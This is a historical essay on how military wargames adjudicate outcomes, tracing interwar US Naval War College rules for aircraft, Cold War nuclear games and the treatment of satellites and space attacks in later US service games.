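# Adjudicating cyber, space and other emerging technologies in military wargames, and what carries over to advanced AI

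## How a wargame decides what happens

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make decisions for opposing sides and deal with the results, without moving real forces. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and to examine plans, weapons and possible wars. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* also defines wargames by choices and their consequences, and adds that the setting must be "safe-to-fail", so that players can risk a bad decision. Wargamers use the term adjudication for deciding what those consequences are, such as whether a ship survives when a player orders a missile fired at it, and what each side learns about the result.

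Adjudication is fairly easy for weapons that armies have fired thousands of times, but much harder when a weapon is secret, has never been used, or has effects that few people understand. Satellite weapons, cyber attacks and advanced AI all raise at least one of these difficulties. Most of the methods wargamers use for them are old, and the oldest come from the nineteenth-century Prussian army.

### From orders to report

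Players command the opposing sides, customarily called Blue and Red. Blue is usually the sponsor's side, and Red is its adversary. A separate group, called control, runs the game, and its umpires (also called adjudicators or assessors) decide outcomes. In the US Naval War College textbook *Fundamentals of War Gaming*, McHugh (1966) compared control to an "all-seeing, all-knowing, strictly impartial deity". Many games also have a white cell, whose members support the umpires and play other people and organizations the players deal with, such as a higher headquarters or an allied government.

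The people in these supporting roles can determine the outcome of a game before anyone adjudicates an engagement. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, describes a 2000 Naval War College game in which a small cell of experts within the control group played Blue's national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, the cell made quick, aggressive decisions, which allowed Blue's commanders to strike first and win a smashing victory. The conclusion after the game was that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel, who chaired the college's wargaming department, thought the leadership cell was too unrealistic for the game to support that conclusion.

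Play proceeds in moves. Each move is a period of game time for which players give orders and umpires give rulings, and it can cover a few minutes in a tactical game or weeks in a strategic one. Before the first move, control gives both sides a general situation, which contains what everyone would know, and gives each side a special situation, which covers its own forces and intelligence.

Suppose the next move covers six hours. Blue orders a destroyer to escort a convoy through a strait, and Red orders a missile boat to attack the escort. Each team enters its orders on a move sheet. Burns's *War Gamers' Handbook* explains that these sheets commonly record the actions, the reasons for them and the intended outcomes. The sheets go to control, where the umpires check that the orders are possible. In an example from McHugh, if the rules set sixteen hours for building a bridge, tanks cannot cross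 it in the tenth hour. The umpires then put both sets of orders on one map, work out where and when the forces meet and which detects the other, and rule on the outcome of the fight.

The umpires still have to decide what each side learns. Red's crew may see a flash on the horizon and report a sinking, while Blue knows that its destroyer is damaged but afloat. The players receive only their own side's version, which in most Naval War College games comes as a morning briefing modelled on an intelligence briefing. They base their next orders on it. Rubel points out that if an umpire reads the wrong weapons table, every later decision that rests on the result is tainted too.

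### Four rulings on one missile

Suppose Red's boat fires one missile at the destroyer with a kill probability of 80%, meaning an 80% chance that the shot disables its target. McHugh used a similar example, a torpedo with an 80% chance of hitting, to distinguish three methods of adjudication. Wargamers have since added a fourth.

Under rigid adjudication, written rules, tables, dice or computer models determine the outcome. The umpire looks up the missile in a results table and rolls a ten-sided die. A roll of one to eight puts the destroyer out of action; otherwise it sails on. This roll is binary, but gamers can also split an attack into steps and rule on each, which became important for cyber attacks. Tables can also grade the damage. The Australian Defence Force's *Adjudication*, a set of course notes, gives a table with a 12% chance of destroying a target, 9% of immobilising it, 14%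 of silencing its weapons and 65% of doing nothing decisive. A random draw of 0.183 falls in the second band, so the target can no longer move. Some games leave out the die and apply the average, so ten missiles like Red's always disable eight ships.

Lieutenant von Reisswitz of the Prussian Guard Artillery devised the first widely recognised wargame, or Kriegsspiel, in 1824. Its rigid rules fixed marching rates and the delay of messages, and umpires used dice to settle losses. The casualty rates seem to have come from theory, and Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870–71 later supplied figures from experience.

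Rigid rulings treat both sides alike, and anyone can trace them afterwards. They are slow to work out by hand. McHugh reports that before the Second World War, three minutes of a naval battle often took more than thirty minutes to evaluate. Computers removed most of that delay, but luck remained a problem. Rubel describes a teaching game in which a small Red force badly damaged a larger Blue fleet by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The odds of that are 0.2 to the fifth power, or about three in ten thousand, the same as the odds of five of Red's missiles all failing. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a Blue player complained. Rubel took the complaint seriously because most wargames run only once, so there are no other runs to reveal that a result was a freak. He also asked what the 20% chance of failure represents. If a missile is 99% reliable as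 a machine, the other nineteen points cover such things as operator error and brilliant manoeuvring by the target, so the die decides matters of human skill that the game may exist to study.

In free adjudication, an expert decides what happens. An umpire who has served on missile boats might note that Red approached from behind an island, judge that the destroyer had no time to react, and rule it disabled. Another might give more weight to the destroyer's decoys and rule a miss. The 80% is at most one of several considerations. General von Verdy du Vernois published a game of this kind, without tables or dice, in 1876, when senior German officers had grown impatient with the old rule books.

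An expert can deal with situations that no rule-writer foresaw. Sources disagree about speed. McHugh calls free adjudication quick, while Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, says it takes a lot of the umpires' time and labour and finds rigid systems fast when they work well. The fifty years of computing between the two sources probably explain much of the difference. A more serious weakness is that the results depend on one person's knowledge and fairness. In McHugh's torpedo example, the umpire who awards a hit is perhaps an old submarine officer. Major C. W. Raymond, an American who had directed such games, wrote in 1881 that a director inevitably ends up following rules of his own, formed "consciously or unconsciously". On his view, the choice was between rules that others had tested and criticised and rules that one man made up as he went.

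In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts with the table's result but may overrule it. If the die shows a nine, which is a miss, the umpire can let the miss stand or can decide that Red's captain handled the boat too well to come away with nothing, and award the kill. Lieutenant Meckel, an instructor at the war school in Hanover, proposed a compromise of this sort in 1875, in which the director would be free of some rules but would still follow those for the effects of fire. The method lets umpires correct a table that fits the case badly, but it also lets them discard results they dislike. McHugh's director might also overrule the die because the game will be better if the ship sinks, which has nothing to do with the weapon.

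Japan's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway, in the spring of 1942, is the standard warning about arbitrary rulings. In the game, land-based aircraft attacked the Japanese carriers, and an umpire following the rules recorded nine hits and two carriers sunk, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who directed the game, reduced the hits to three and the carriers sunk to one, then let the sunken carrier take part in the next operation. These and other arbitrary rulings all favoured Japan.

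In matrix adjudication, which Chris Engle developed around the early 1990s, players argue openly about whether an action succeeds. Red's player argues that the missile should succeed because it flies low and the destroyer's crew has been on alert for three days. Blue answers that a patrol aircraft gave warning and that the decoys were ready. The umpire weighs the arguments, perhaps lowers the odds of success from 80% to 60%, and rolls dice. In some versions the players agree on the odds themselves. The Australian Defence Force notes suggest limiting each speaker to the three best reasons to keep debate short.

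A matrix game needs no lookup table, draws on what everybody in the room knows, and produces reasons that analysts can record. But it takes up everybody's time, as Turnitsa observes of open discussion generally, and a confident speaker may shift the odds more than the facts justify. The debate adds little when the question is how a well-tested missile will perform, and is more useful for questions that weapons tests can't answer, such as whether a neutral country will close its ports.

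### What a results table needs

The simplest way to get a figure like the 80% is to count hits. In McHugh's example, a gun that scores 423 hits in 846 shots at a given range and target has a hit probability of 423/846, or 0.5. With that many shots, the usual 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way. Five hits in ten shots would also give 0.5, but with a margin of about thirty points.

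A figure like this is worth using in a game only if the weapon stays much the same between the trials and the war, the target resembles the one in the trials, and there is data from tests or battle. Forces must also use the weapon repeatedly, both to build up the data and because an average over many shots is a poor guide to what happens when a country fires a weapon once.

Even ordinary guns meet these conditions imperfectly. Major Livermore, who wrote the first major American work on wargaming, admitted in his 1898 edition that there had been no recent war against which to test his estimates. The war with Spain then settled several open questions about new weapons. McHugh says that when gamers lacked data on foreign equipment, they customarily used figures for similar equipment on their own side. Test results were also uncertain, because the manufacturer's engineers might have operated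 the equipment instead of ordinary sailors. Tables also become outdated, and NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that industrial-age tables would reduce or destroy confidence in a game about future digital combat.

For newer weapons the gaps are wider, and they fall in different places.

| Condition | Cyber attack | Missile fired at a satellite | Untested weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable weapon | Missing: one software repair can make the attack useless | Largely met: the missile is a fixed piece of hardware | Missing while engineers are still changing the design |
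| Known target | Often missing: success depends on details of a network that the attacker sees only in part | Partly met: observers can track the orbit, but the owner may hide its defences | Met if the target is a familiar one |
| Data from tests or battle | Thin: a result on one network may not hold on another | Thin: countries have run few tests, on targets of their own | Missing |
| Repeated use | Often missing: an attack can show the defender what to repair | Missing: no long record of firings exists | Missing |

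Jamming a satellite's signals is closer to gunfire than the table's satellite column suggests, because forces do it often and can see the results. Cyber attacks are the hardest of the three to make a table for. With anti-satellite missiles, the main problem is too few trials, and more would improve the estimate. More trials of a cyber attack help much less if the attack and the network both change before the war.

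McHugh describes two long-standing ways to fill such gaps. The analyst can ask experienced officers and turn their educated guesses into numbers, or run a smaller tactical game and feed its result into the larger one. Both methods produce a figure for the table, but an 80% based on three officers' guesses looks the same there as an 80% measured on a firing range, and is used with the die in the same way. A rigid ruling on a new weapon may therefore be a free ruling made months earlier, when the table was being written. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the common methods break down on novel problems with little experience or data, such as information warfare, partly because umpires are actually dominant players.

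### Plausible outcomes and predicted ones

An outcome is plausible if it could happen and informed people accept that it follows from the orders. Predicting an outcome means claiming that it is likely, and preferably saying how likely. Professional wargamers usually aim only for plausibility. According to the Australian Defence Force notes, rulings should be plausible and timely. NATO Allied Command Transformation states that wargames give insight into possible outcomes but should not be used alone to predict probable ones.

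A game's course depends on its players, and different players would make different decisions. A single run also cannot show how often a result would recur. Rubel adds that war contains important elements that nobody understands well enough to model, so a game can offer at most "indicative" knowledge of what might happen and which causes might lead to which effects. He gives more weight to a rigid game if its rules represent reality well. In a free game, the control team sometimes starts with the situation the next move requires and works backwards to the losses that must have produced it. Such a game cannot show who would win, but it can still expose a flaw in a plan.

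The umpire's original ruling in the Midway rehearsal was a poor prediction. It had land-based planes sinking two Japanese carriers, whereas American carrier aircraft sank four in the actual battle. But the ruling was very useful as a plausible outcome, because it showed that the carriers could be caught while their own aircraft were away attacking the island.

Plausibility, however, depends on who is judging. Officers who have spent their careers around missiles can tell when a ruling on a missile is absurd. When nobody in the room has seen a weapon used, players may accept a wrong ruling or reject a right one, so their agreement is weak evidence that the umpire was correct.

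## Aircraft and atomic weapons, 1919 to the 1980s

In February 1921, before the US Navy had an aircraft carrier in service, a congressional committee asked Rear Admiral William Sims, president of the Naval War College, how many officers shared his faith in air power. Sims replied that the college would give one group of officers a fleet with many carriers, give another a battleship fleet, and play out the battle. He said he could report the result only "when we decide what the rules are to be", as Horwood and Price (2021) recount in *'A Fundamental Weapon'*.

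Those rules were hard to write because the college had almost no evidence on aircraft, whereas for naval guns it had practice results and hit rates from the First World War. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2017), a history based on the surviving game records, reports that as late as 1935 Rear Admiral Ernest King, who ran the Navy's aviation bureau, noted that every naval weapon except aircraft had been properly tested in war.

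### Numbers for an untested weapon

The college used fixed rules to decide most attacks and left the game's director to decide whatever the rules didn't cover. Its common unit of damage was one penetrating hit from a 14-inch shell, and a battleship could take perhaps ten to twenty of these. The 1923 rules gave bombers attacking a large ship one hit for every two bombs dropped from 1,500 feet or below, and one for every ten dropped from 12,000 feet. A year later the staff acknowledged that these rates held only for target practice, and cut them by 40% for bombers that met much stronger fighter opposition.

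For fights between aircraft, the 1923 umpires used Lanchester's square law, which makes a force's fighting strength proportional to the square of its numbers. If 50 fighters met 40 torpedo bombers, the ratio of their strengths was 2,500 to 1,600, or 25 to 16. The two sides together normally lost 10% of their aircraft every nine minutes, which meant nine of the 90 in the first nine minutes. The umpire split the nine in the ratio 25 to 16, gave the larger share to the weaker side, and rounded both numbers up, for a loss of six bombers and four fighters. The 10% was a guess, as was the assumption that a torpedo bomber fought as well as a fighter.

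Bombing tests helped less than their fame suggests. In 1920 the Navy set off charges on the old battleship *Indiana* to measure damage, and dropped dummy bombs to measure accuracy. In July 1921, aircraft under Army Brigadier General William Mitchell sank the captured German battleship *Ostfriesland* with 2,000-pound bombs. Horwood and Price note that Mitchell continued the attack past an agreed point, so the ship sank before the Navy could inspect the damage. As far as the Navy knew, no aircraft that had yet flown from a carrier could carry a bomb capable of harming a major ship.

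The damage values in the rules then rose and fell for years. In 1925 a 1,000-pound bomb counted as two 14-inch hits. In 1931 it counted as a quarter of a hit against a carrier. This rose to three quarters of a hit in 1933, and in 1937 to two hits above the waterline plus three quarters of a hit below it. Friedman found no sign that the college drew on the air fighting in Spain or China for its rules, so combat evidence does not appear to explain these changes.

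Estimates of accuracy had a firmer basis because the fleet could practise bombing. In 1929 the staff added dive bombing, in which the pilot points the aircraft at the ship and releases the bomb at low altitude.

| Rules | Chance of hitting a large ship | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 80%, pulling out of the dive at 500 feet | Practice conditions |
| 1931 | 54%, pulling out at 500 feet | Practice rate, less a quarter for war conditions |
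| 1933 | 40%, unopposed | Results from the annual gunnery exercises |
| 1936 | 28% | Exercise average of 37.5%, less a quarter for the "fog of war" |
| 1937 | 16% | Perhaps a belief that machine guns had beaten the dive bomber |

By 1936 the value was based mostly on a count of real hits, with one deduction that was a guess. Friedman judges that the war showed even the later figures to be rather optimistic. The war also showed that dive bombers could hit moving ships and that level bombers, which fly straight over the target, generally could not. The earlier tables had reflected that difference, but the 1937 revision largely removed it, giving level bombers a 15% chance of a hit from 6,000 feet and dive bombers 16%.

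### From a guess to a revised rule

The time a carrier needed between landings is the clearest case of games and exercises correcting each other. The 1923 rules set it at two minutes. If aircraft could stay up for two hours, a carrier could operate at most 60 of them, because any more would run out of fuel waiting to land. The landing interval therefore mattered as much as the size of the ship.

In a 1925 game, an American fleet with two large carriers fought a British fleet with six small ones and roughly the same number of aircraft. When the umpires stopped play after 87 moves, bombs had wrecked both American flight decks, while all six British carriers were still working. The staff recommended building more small carriers, because a group of them could launch and land aircraft on several decks at once and would not lose half its air power to one hit.

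Captain Joseph Reeves, who had done well in a 1924 game at the college, took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in September 1925. His only carrier was the small *Langley*. That December its crew needed 35 minutes to land and stow ten aircraft, or three and a half minutes each, so the guess in the rules had been generous. Landings were slow because the crew lowered each aircraft into the hangar before the next could land. Reeves had them push aircraft to the front of the deck instead, behind a wire barrier that protected the parked aircraft from the next arrival. By August 1926 the interval between landings was 90 seconds.

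The staff then changed the rule to one minute in 1929 and half a minute in 1933. At half a minute, the earlier arithmetic allows 240 aircraft, far more than any carrier could hold. The staff also shortened launch times, and the two changes removed much of the small carriers' advantage. By then the Navy had designed a small carrier, the *Ranger*, on the earlier reasoning. A wrong value in the rules could therefore affect real ships for years after the staff corrected it.

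The games influenced the design of flight decks, and the new decks in turn led to changes in the rules. Players kept losing carriers to a few bombs, and under the 1928 rules a ship could be out of action for up to 20 days while its crew made temporary repairs. The Navy built light decks that crews could mend quickly, and the 1937 rules cut the repair time for minor damage to 12 hours. Friedman argues that without such decks the United States would have had no working carriers in the Pacific at vital moments in 1942–43.

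Friedman also credits the games with Reeves's landing methods, and credits those methods with giving three American carriers at Midway about as many aircraft as four Japanese ones. The evidence that the games influenced Reeves is circumstantial. He attended the college and then acted as a player worried about landing times would, but there is no record of how he reacted to the games.

### Why it worked

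Much of the games' value came from repetition. Successive classes played variations on the same war against Japan, with officers on both sides trying to win. In *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a recorded Hoover Institution discussion, Friedman says that when the Navy asked how carriers should operate, the college's president could report in what percentage of the 1930 games players had used them each way. Rubel's *The Medium Is the Message* (2019) adds that students could try odd ideas without fear of embarrassment or punishment, and that the fleet later tested some of those ideas in experiments.

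The rules also kept up with the technology. Aircraft improved quickly by the standards of the time, but the staff revised the aircraft rules almost every year. A new carrier took several years to design and build, and treaties limited the number of large ships. The staff could also relax the limits of existing aircraft in a game to see what a few years of progress might bring, though many officers in the fleet thought this made the results artificial.

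The Navy could also check a value on real ships, during gunnery practice and in the large exercises at sea, called Fleet Problems, that it held between 1923 and 1940. Until 1934 the college was part of the office of the Navy's top officer, so its findings reached the people who wrote war plans and could order trials.

The staff could not correct the rules this way where peacetime trials failed to imitate combat. They could not test the air combat table by having pilots shoot each other down, so they tried using film from cameras mounted on aircraft guns, which they knew was far from adequate. By 1938 the rules had fighters with a two-to-one advantage losing 30% of their aircraft to shoot down 20% of the bombers, which Friedman calls wildly unrealistic. By 1939 the fleet was firing anti-aircraft guns at drones. These flimsy targets often survived explosions that should have destroyed them,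 but the staff kept the old values for anti-aircraft fire in the 1941 rules.

Rule-writers could also distort a table on purpose. Friedman says that Sims gave British ships more powerful guns than they really had, then used the games to argue that the United States had got a bad deal in the Washington naval treaty.

In the most influential game of the period, played in 1933, the American fleet crossed the Pacific to relieve Manila and, as usual, beat the Japanese. A captain who evaluated the games pointed out that most of the American battleships had underwater damage and that there were no docks in the southern Philippines to repair them. Japan's ships could go home for repairs, but the American ones would eventually sink at anchor. This problem did not depend on fine distinctions between hit rates. The Navy dropped its plan for a direct advance and adopted a step-by-step campaign through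 the islands.

### Nimitz and the kamikaze

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who studied at the college in the early 1920s and commanded the Pacific Fleet in the war, gave the games their best-known praise. In an October 1960 remark that McHugh printed, he said that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze, the Japanese suicide air attacks. *Wargame History Winning a Future War* (2019), Rocky Mountain Navy's review of Friedman's book, quotes a milder version, in which someone at the college had at one time or another experienced everything that later happened except the kamikaze.

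The stronger version is false if it means that the games covered the whole war. They included no large submarine campaign against Japanese trade, although the US Navy fought one with great success. The staff did not foresee how fast construction crews could build airfields on captured islands. Their rules left out the danger of the enclosed hangars on Japanese carriers, where an explosion did far more harm than in an open American hangar, so players had little warning of what happened to the four Japanese carriers at Midway. The 1941 rules mentioned radar only as a "secret" device that players could ask the director for. The rules also gave a prominent place to gas bombs, which neither navy used against the other.

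The milder version is closer to the truth. Players faced night torpedo attacks, heavy losses of pilots and a long series of battles across the Pacific, all of which later happened in the war. But after two decades of games, almost any event would have resembled something from an earlier game. The remark is good evidence that officers had practised a wide range of situations, but not that the umpires' rulings were accurate.

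### Atomic weapons

None of the interwar rules covered the atomic bomb, which was first used at the end of the war. The Navy's old arrangement also ended after 1945. The college set up a separate research department in 1951, and Rubel argues that student games gradually became a way of teaching skills, while innovation moved to the laboratories. The Pentagon came to use computer models for much of its work comparing proposed weapons. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, contrasts this with wartime operations research, in which scientists watched real operations, built a model, proposed a change and then collected more data. Analysts could not use that method for weapons that did not yet exist, because there were no operations to watch.

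Nuclear weapons were unusual because their physical effects soon became well known. Test explosions supplied figures for blast, heat and radiation, and showed what a burst in space does to satellites. An umpire who knew the size of a bomb and its distance from a city could look up the damage with more confidence than the college ever had in its bomb tables. No test could show whether a government would order an attack or how its enemy would respond. The only two uses in war, both in August 1945, were against a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

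Designers of political-military games dealt with this by letting the players decide whether to launch, rather than rolling a die. Teams of officials or experts acted as governments in a crisis. Each team debated what to do and wrote down its move, and the control team used free adjudication to work out the consequences and present a new situation. If the players launched, the umpires could use the physical data.

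This meant the umpire didn't have to invent a probability, but the result depended heavily on who was playing. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes the Cold War Games that researchers created in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. RAND's mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while its social scientists held back. We can't tell from this contrast alone whether the difference came from the players' training or from the way they ran their games.

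The main evidence on how senior US officials played comes from declassified records of Cold War games. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied these records and found that the officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They wanted to avoid provoking nuclear retaliation, worried about their reputations, or thought that conventional weapons would work better. The last reason depends partly on adjudication, because players had less need for nuclear weapons if control's rulings favored conventional forces.

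The sample is also limited to games whose records survived and that the government agreed to release, and the players were Americans. They knew that nobody would die, which could have made them more reckless than real leaders, although worrying about how colleagues would judge them could have made them more careful. Because the games differed in scenario and players, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one factor. Later researchers tackled this problem by running games as experiments.

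Hanley defends expert players as a source of evidence, provided that analysts test the experts' reliability like any other part of a theory. The Navy could check its staff's estimate for a dive bomber against hits on a target, but there is no comparable record for checking officials who play a nuclear crisis. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, a review of Pauly's study, observes that real US leaders have almost never used nuclear weapons, with President Truman as the exception. That agrees with what the players did, but it is weak confirmation because few of those leaders faced a crisis as severe as those a game can pose.

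## Space systems, 1989 to the present

In the interwar games, a bomb hit took something out of the battle, such as a flight deck or a ship, and the umpire could work out what the fleet had left. Satellites are harder to rule on because they rarely destroy anything. They give troops their position, relay messages, photograph the enemy and warn of missile launches. If Red disables one, Blue still has all its tanks and aircraft, but the umpire has to decide how much worse Blue's forces will navigate, communicate or see, and how much that matters in the fighting.

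Cunning (1989), in *Space Asset Modeling for Wargame Integration*, described what each US military service would lose without satellites. Ground commanders would lose communications, weather data and navigation. The Navy would lose all of these and some weapon accuracy, because its ships relied on satellites to fix their positions. Cunning, an Air Force officer studying at the Army War College, added that satellite services had become so easy to use that commanders did not realise they were using them. Commanders who are unaware that they depend on a satellite service may not think to ask whether it has failed.

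### From lost signals to missed targets

A Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver normally needs signals from four satellites to work out its position. Suppose Red disables half of the roughly 30 GPS satellites on the day Blue plans to drop 20 GPS-guided bombs on 20 bunkers. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Step | Figure | What an umpire could base it on |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites disabled | 15 of 30 | A guess about Red's weapons |
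| Time with fewer than four usable satellites over the target | 30% | A calculation from the orbits, once the umpire knows which satellites have failed |
| Bombs dropped during those gaps | 30% | A guess that Blue keeps to its schedule |
| Typical miss with GPS | 5 metres | Trials, if Blue will share them; a guess here |
| Typical miss without GPS, using the bomb's own motion sensors | 30 metres | Trials, if Blue will share them; a guess here |
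| Largest miss that still destroys a bunker | 10 metres | A guess about how Red built it |
| Effect of the surviving bunkers | Blue's advance loses a day | A guess |

The typical miss, m, is the distance from the target within which half the bombs land. If the misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance of landing within a distance r of the target is 1 − 0.5^((r/m)^2). With GPS, r/m is 2, so a bomb has a 94% chance of destroying its bunker. Without GPS, r/m is one third and the chance falls to 7%. If 30% of the bombs fall during gaps, the average chance is 0.7 × 94% plus 0.3 × 7%, or about 68%. Blue then destroys 13 or 14 bunkers instead of about 19.

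The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the gaps last 10% of the time and the typical miss without GPS is 15 metres, Blue destroys 17 bunkers. If the gaps last 60% of the time and the typical miss is 30 metres, it destroys eight. Depending on the guesses, the same attack therefore reduces the number of bunkers Blue destroys by anywhere from about one to about ten.

Blue's planners could also use the satellites' predictable orbits to work out when the gaps will come, and bomb at other times. The umpire would then have to delay the raid instead of making the bombs miss. The last row of the table has the weakest support, because no trial of a bomb or a satellite shows how six or seven surviving bunkers affect an army's advance.

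An umpire with only ten minutes may skip all this and announce that Blue's bombing will be a quarter less effective for two days. This is an effects-based ruling, which decides what a capability does to the other side without modelling how it works. It keeps the game moving, but players can't see the guesses behind it, and a Blue player who would have bombed between the gaps has no specific step to dispute.

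### The first satellite models

Few wargames in 1989 included any part of such a chain. Cunning found that US Space Command tested satellites in two computer models, one of land war and one of naval war, both run with very little human involvement. The Pentagon's Joint Staff had no space model. The officers responsible for the US nuclear war plan regularly played it against an imaginary Soviet plan, but they represented space with little more than a few assumptions about how high-altitude nuclear explosions would affect communications.

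The Naval War College was the exception, because it had linked a satellite model to its main wargaming computer. The model updated satellite support to aircraft every six minutes of game time and to ships every thirty. But it included only existing satellites whose performance data its contractor could obtain, and much of that data was secret. The model could teach officers about current satellites but could not represent future ones. In the 1920s, by contrast, the college's staff could try out a better aircraft by changing a line in the rules.

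Cunning proposed a space module that designers could add to existing games, since replacing the games would cost too much. The module would determine how satellites affected communications, navigation, target searches, the guidance of weapons in flight and damage assessment. Cunning thought programmers could simulate orbits easily and anti-satellite weapons acceptably. The biggest difficulty was the decision to use such a weapon, which somebody had to make before the run started if the simulation had no players.

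By the late 1990s a few specialists were bringing space models to the large annual games that each service held. Haffa and Patton's *Wargames* (2001) describes them carrying their computers and software from one war college to another and improving their methods as they went. Haffa and Patton had played for both Blue and Red in these games and had also umpired them. They cite a 1998 conference paper by Garret Schneider, Kathy Sadler and Steve Harrison, *Incorporating Space Systems into Wargames*, on what they consider the root problem for a gamer, how to quantify the loss of a satellite's services. Nine years after Cunning's study, software could do the orbital part of the work, but the later steps still depended heavily on judgment.

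### The Army After Next winter game, 1997

The US Army started its Army After Next project in February 1996 to study war about thirty years ahead. The project's first big strategic game ran from 27 January to 6 February 1997 at Carlisle Barracks, Pennsylvania, with more than 400 participants. The Army's *Annual Report on The Army After Next (AAN) Project* (1997) gives the official account.

The game was set in 2020. Red, a major military power, invaded Ukraine, and Blue, the United States, came to Ukraine's defence. A third power, Pink, opposed Blue in the Pacific. Blue's newest ground units could fly from the United States and be fighting within two days. They expected to know far more about the battlefield than the enemy did, and much of that knowledge came through satellites.

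Red attacked the satellites as soon as Blue deployed. Its players reasoned that their forces knew the ground and already had the initiative, so Red would gain if both sides lost the use of satellites. According to *Nuclear Attack on U.S. Space-Based Assets* (Sliwa 1998), a master's thesis inspired by the game, Red began with lasers and finished by detonating about 30 nuclear weapons in space. The explosions affected every country's satellites in low and medium orbits in the region.

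Umpires decided the results with a mixture of computer simulation and expert judgment. For ground combat they could draw on a series of smaller games from late 1996, whose designers had tried to move beyond attrition formulas like the Lanchester law that the Naval War College used in 1923. Space weapons were harder to assess, and Killebrew (1998), who had been the project's deputy director, writes in *Learning from Wargames* that the expert assessors relied on "best-guess" simulations of them. Such a simulation can be no more accurate than the guesses it uses, and the same is true of a results table filled in from officers' estimates.

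The umpires had firmer evidence for the nuclear explosions than for the lasers. In the 1962 Starfish Prime test, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton device 248 miles above the Pacific, and the resulting radiation, trapped around the Earth, damaged at least three satellites. Sliwa explains that an explosion in space produces no shock wave in the vacuum, but that its X-rays travel thousands of miles and can wreck a satellite's electronics. The umpires therefore had good reason to rule that Red would disable satellites, but they could not determine from the test how many satellites of 2020 would fail, or how quickly.

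Some people objected that the attack was unrealistic because American satellites would have detected so many missile launches, and the government would have concluded that a nuclear attack was under way and probably launched its own weapons. According to Sliwa, many observers of the game replied that Red could have used far fewer missiles for the same purpose without provoking that response. Starfish Prime supports the claim that fewer missiles would be enough, since one explosion damaged three satellites by accident. The US Army's report also refers to a "handful" of nuclear weapons destroying an entire fleet of satellites. It is less certain that a smaller launch would avoid retaliation. In its first minutes, a missile bound for space can look much like one bound for a city, and nobody knows how a president would react to three launches instead of 30.

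Both sides were careful to spare the satellites they used to watch each other's nuclear forces. This restraint is hard to reconcile with an indiscriminate nuclear attack, unless those satellites orbited too high for the explosions to harm them.

Blue's official policy treated an attack on its satellites much like an attack on its territory, but Blue at first chose not to strike the bases in Red that supported the space attack. It then inserted computer viruses into Red's control systems, used drones armed with lasers, and finally bombed the bases. The former official Richard Armitage, who played Blue's President, kept asking about the losses in space, "So what does this mean?" Another player thought that Blue had lost "only space stuff". Both needed to know how the loss of a satellite would leave a unit unable to do its job.

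In this game, the loss of satellites had very little effect on the battle in Ukraine. Blue's ground combat lasted less than 60 hours, so the war ended before the losses could affect it, and high-altitude drones took over some of the satellites' work. The damage was greater elsewhere. Blue's Pacific campaign, which was just beginning when play stopped, was partly blind, and the Army thought that global logistics would have suffered immediately. In late February the Army ran several follow-up games, including one that changed the form of Red's attack in space but had much the same outcome.

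This is weak evidence that an army can do without satellites. The US Army admitted that the umpires had favoured Blue, partly because they knew Blue's forces better, and a quick Blue victory left little time for the losses to matter. Blue's players also wanted a diplomatic solution and Red's President was reluctant to attack, so control started the war itself using injects, which are events that a game's designers introduce as fact whatever the players do.

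Even so, the game had great influence. Killebrew reports that space was a principal battlefield in every major service game that followed. Killebrew also warns that some non-nuclear space weapons could give their owner a nearly decisive advantage at the start of a war, which the winter game had not shown. Killebrew says that nobody had anticipated the winter game's significant findings, but also writes in the same article that the planners had expected the games to highlight the importance of space.

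The game's best findings did not depend on accurate hit rates. Plausible rulings were enough to expose Blue's weaknesses, as with the two carriers sunk in the Midway rehearsal. Blue had no spare satellites ready to launch, and any replacements would have arrived too late to help in Ukraine. It also had no worked-out policy for responding to an attack in space, and its leaders did not understand what satellites did for their forces.

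### Satellites as sanctuaries and as perfect sensors

In other games, the players left satellites alone, so the umpires had no satellite losses to rule on. Haffa and Patton saw players on both sides treat space weapons as "silver bullets" to be used only as a last resort, since an attack in orbit might escalate the war on the ground. That fear is reasonable for a government, but a game in which nobody attacks a satellite cannot show how much a force needs satellites or how they would work alongside aircraft and ships in a real campaign.

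The opposite habit was to assume that satellites would work perfectly. Haffa and Patton give the example of a radar in space that would do the work of two kinds of Air Force aircraft, Joint STARS (which tracks ground vehicles) and AWACS (which tracks aircraft). Players called it "JWACS". It covered far more territory than the aircraft could and put no crews at risk, and in the games its view was close to perfect.

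A real radar satellite in low orbit passes over a target and then leaves a gap in coverage until the next one arrives. It must also shut down at times to recharge its batteries, and engineers cannot easily upgrade it after launch. The gaps alone could change an umpire's ruling. A column of vehicles moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 20 kilometres in a 20-minute gap, which may be enough to reach cover in a town or forest. If the umpire shows Blue the column continuously, Blue's missiles hit targets that a real satellite would have lost.

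Haffa and Patton point out that such results could support a service's plans to move surveillance into space. Assuming that nobody attacks satellites has a similar effect on the results, because Blue is never harmed by depending on them. A game that makes both assumptions overstates how useful satellites are and hides the harm Blue would suffer without them.

Games could be wrong about Red's satellites in a similar way. Kagan (1998), in *Star Wars in Real Life*, criticises the Army After Next game of April 1998 for not challenging the belief that Blue would keep its own view of the battlefield and deny Red one. In Kagan's counterexample, the United States destroys Iraq's satellites, but Iraq keeps buying pictures from Russia, China and private companies. The pictures arrive up to an hour late, which makes them too old for hitting moving tanks but good enough for hitting a supply base.

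Blue could blind the neutral satellites with lasers, but Russia and China might treat that as an act of war. A company whose satellites Blue had blinded might retaliate by shutting down communications that American forces and businesses used. An umpire who removes Red's satellites from the game therefore has to decide what Red can buy from others, and the white cell has to play the sellers. Kagan's case is hypothetical, but a purely technical model would leave out this step.

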